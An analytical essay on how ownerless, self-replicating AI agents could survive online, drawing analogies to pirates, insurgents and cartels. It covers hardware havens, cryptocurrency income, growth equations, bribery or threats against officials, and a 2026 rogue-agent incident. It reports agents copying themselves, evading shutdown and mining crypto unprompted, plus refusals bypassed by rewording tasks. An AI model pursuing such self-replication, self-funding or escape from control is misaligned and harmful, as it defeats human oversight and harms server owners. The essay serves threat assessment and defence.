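An agent needs a computer with enough memory and suitable chips, whose owner doesn't check what the computer is doing, much as pirates needed a beach where nobody would attack them for a couple of weeks. Only a small share of the servers that can be reached over the internet have such chips. These servers are also expensive, so their owners probably watch them more closely than they would an old office computer.

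This obstacle is shrinking because smaller models keep getting better. The Qwen model that copied itself across three continents runs on a single chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour. An agent might also rent its haven openly. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, told Gulf News that an agent could pay for its own outside computing or run at the expense of people who don't know it is there. In either case, its developer could no longer switch it off.

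National borders help agents as they helped insurgents. The Qwen agent copied itself to another country as easily as to the next machine, but people trying to remove the copies would need help from several governments. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports that the researchers expect a "jurisdictional nightmare". *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that no central authority governs agents on the open internet, and that the organization that deployed them cannot apply many of the controls.

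Still, every chip is in some country, and the police there can unplug it if they find it and want to. An agent's haven therefore resembles Puntland's coast more than empty mountains, because it depends on authorities that could act but don't.

### Revenue

*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025) explains why cryptocurrency would suit an agent with no owner. A bank can freeze an account or reverse a payment, but for most cryptocurrencies no single company or government can do either. Accounts also carry no names, so investigators may not know that an AI system controls one.

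AI agents have already handled large sums. Someone gave an agent called Terminal of Truths a wallet containing a little-known digital token, and the agent's promotion of the token pushed its value past $1 million. Another agent, trying to send a stranger a $100 tip, sent tokens worth $450,000. A third lost $100,000 when an attacker gave it a false command. An ownerless agent that lost its money in either of these ways would have nobody to replace it.

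Researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba found that an agent they were developing had begun mining cryptocurrency without being told to. Agents may therefore look for income even when nobody has asked them to.

Marino and Juels accept that governments keep some control. Governments can pressure the exchanges that turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money, and issuers of some digital currencies tied to the dollar can freeze funds. An agent can avoid some of these controls, for example by using an exchange in a country with few rules, but each control makes its income less reliable. Fraud, like piracy, also gives victims a reason to hunt whoever robbed them.

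### Recruitment and the growth condition

A guerrilla commander has to persuade, pay or frighten each recruit, then train him. A copied agent needs no training because it has all the original's skills as soon as it starts, but it may still refuse to take part. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, refused in 46 of 82 runs of the replication experiment. But refusals were inconsistent, and the researchers could often get around them by describing the task differently.

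So far, models seem to copy themselves mainly when someone tells them to or when a test is designed to provoke it. Air and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has seen no spontaneous attempts. Models' scores on the institute's replication tests rose from 5 to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025.

Unlike a human recruit, a new copy of an agent doesn't have to be persuaded to join, but it needs hardware. A population that funds itself grows only if its agents earn enough, after running costs, to add copies faster than defenders shut them down. The table follows an invented population of 1,000 agents for a month. Each agent earns $1,300 and pays $1,080 to rent a chip at $1.50 an hour. Setting up a new copy costs $1,100.

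| Invented example | Light enforcement | Strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Agents at the start | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Earnings | $1,300,000 | $1,300,000 |
| Running costs | $1,080,000 | $1,080,000 |
| Left for new copies | $220,000 | $220,000 |
| New copies | 200 | 200 |
| Agents shut down | 150 | 250 |
| Agents at the end | 1,050 | 950 |

After a year at these rates, there would be about 1,800 agents under light enforcement and 540 under strict enforcement. Installing copies faster would not help the agents, because each one needs five months to save for a copy that takes less than an hour to install.

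Agents that steal their hardware don't have to save for it. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, describe this case with a simple equation:

change in *N* per round = *N*(*κq* − *μ*)

Here *N* is the number of agents, and *q* is the chance that one agent's attempt to add others succeeds. *κ* is the number of agents a successful attempt adds, and *μ* is the share of agents lost in each round. The population grows if *κq* is larger than *μ*, however few agents it starts with.

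In the last step of the copying experiment, a larger Qwen model succeeded in 6 percent of the runs it did not refuse. At that rate, an agent would need about 17 attempts on average just to replace itself before someone removed it. It may have time for that, since a successful copy took 30 to 60 minutes and companies typically need ten days to detect an intruder, but each attempt would require another weakly defended computer with the right chips. The researchers' public simulator assumes an unlimited supply of such computers and produces 13,000 copies of an Opus-based agent in twelve hours, which they call an upper limit.

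### When agents work together

Cooperation may change the growth condition. If larger groups are better at breaking into computers, *q* rises with *N*, so a population can shrink while it is small but grow once it passes a certain size. Biologists have found the same pattern in animals that survive better in large groups.

In one of Crawley and Tanaka's illustrations, 16 cooperating agents succeed 10 percent of the time but would have to succeed 20 percent of the time to make up for their losses. Each doubling of the population cuts the chance of failure by only about 2 percent, but a population of more than about 463 would still grow. A company that tested these agents in a group of 16 would see no danger. OpenAI has published results on cybersecurity tasks for groups of up to 16 agents, but it has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem.

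Crawley and Tanaka don't claim that any current population is near such a threshold. Their model assumes that hardware never becomes scarce and that a large population is no easier to detect than a small one. The second assumption is doubtful, since 1,200 agents filling a message board are easier to notice than 16. Human groups had the same problem. Uganda's rebels needed to grow to become viable, but every new follower might give them away.

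Agents would also need people for some jobs, such as moving equipment or signing a lease. Marino and Juels think hiring would be easier with programs that release payment automatically once the work is done, because neither side would have to trust the other. The person hired might not know that an AI system was paying. But people can quit or go to the police, so an agent that relied on them would lose some of the advantage of being able to copy itself.

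### Protection

The Sicilian Mafia could offer politicians votes and threaten those who let it down. An agent with cryptocurrency could offer a bribe, but it would have to hire someone to carry out a physical threat. It might threaten to publish stolen files instead. In Dal Bó and colleagues' model of bribes and threats, a group that cannot threaten officials has to pay them more.

Agents might also find people willing to protect them without pay. Bengio and colleagues note that people are becoming emotionally attached to AI systems, and that some may try to remove restrictions on them for ethical reasons. They don't know how common such motives are.

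Being useful to people may be an ownerless AI agent's best protection. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models competing families of AI systems that sometimes fail together because they share weights or infrastructure. If people mainly restart the systems that have helped them, those systems recover sooner, so competition can favour helpful behaviour. The advantage weakens if people cannot tell which systems helped, or if the systems learn to restart themselves. Colonial merchants similarly protected pirates who were useful to them, and stopped when piracy began to cost them money.

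### Late recognition

OpenAI detected unusual activity on 19 July 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026). Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion three days earlier, and the break-in had begun around 10 July. The agents' unauthorized communication may have started as early as May.

That is much faster than Iraq's government, which had years to notice the Islamic State's recovery, but slow compared with agents that can make a copy in an hour. OpenAI also had the advantage of running the agents on its own systems. An outsider would have a harder time noticing copies, because the large file transfers and heavy chip use needed to copy an AI model are also normal in legitimate AI work.

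False alarms are also a problem. In November 2026, computer failures hit Microsoft, an airline, a bank and the US aviation authority. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin repeated an unnamed contact's belief that superintelligence might be responsible, although he said he was 98 percent certain these were not cyberattacks. Investigators traced the failures to ordinary causes, such as a software bug and the installation of a router.

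Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm than the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. If nothing like it is possible by September 2027, he will have been wrong about the timing.

### No bodies and no leader

Agents have no bodies, so they cannot occupy a district, and they have no villagers to hide them. In Uganda, people kept quiet about rebels partly because their relatives kept quiet too. The owner of a hijacked server has no such reason to keep quiet and will normally want the intruder gone. Agents would also find it hard to tax people or judge their disputes, which is how many armed groups became a threat to the state. They might still threaten the state by controlling networks that a government cannot work without.

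On the other hand, ownerless agents have no leader to arrest. Each copy contains everything needed to start again, so defenders have to disable them all. Identical agents may also avoid the fights over command that Mexican cartels have had. But, as with Wijk's cells, identical copies share the same flaws.

Punishment may work less well against ownerless AI agents than against human groups. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) notes that defence planning assumes human enemies, and that a powerful rogue system might be impossible to deter. Lo and Zhao find that even when agents respond to penalties, harsh penalties can favour those that hide what they do over those that behave well, if people judge agents' behaviour imperfectly. The likely result is concealment rather than the open violence in Lessing's theory of drug wars.

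### Defenders have agents too

Colombia needed years to train soldiers and buy helicopters, but a company can put thousands of AI agents to work on its own defences as soon as it can pay for the computing. These agents can look for weaknesses and repair them before an attacker arrives. Few computers have both suitable chips and weak defences, so every repair also removes a possible haven. Defenders can also work openly, and they would have better models if Ngo is right that ownerless agents would fall behind the leading AI companies.

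But defenders have to protect many machines, including some that their owners have forgotten, while an agent needs to find only one that the defenders missed. The Decoder reports that the researchers who ran the copying experiment expect AI agents to take over most of the work on both sides, and nobody yet knows which side will gain more. That may depend partly on how quickly people install the fixes that the defending agents recommend.
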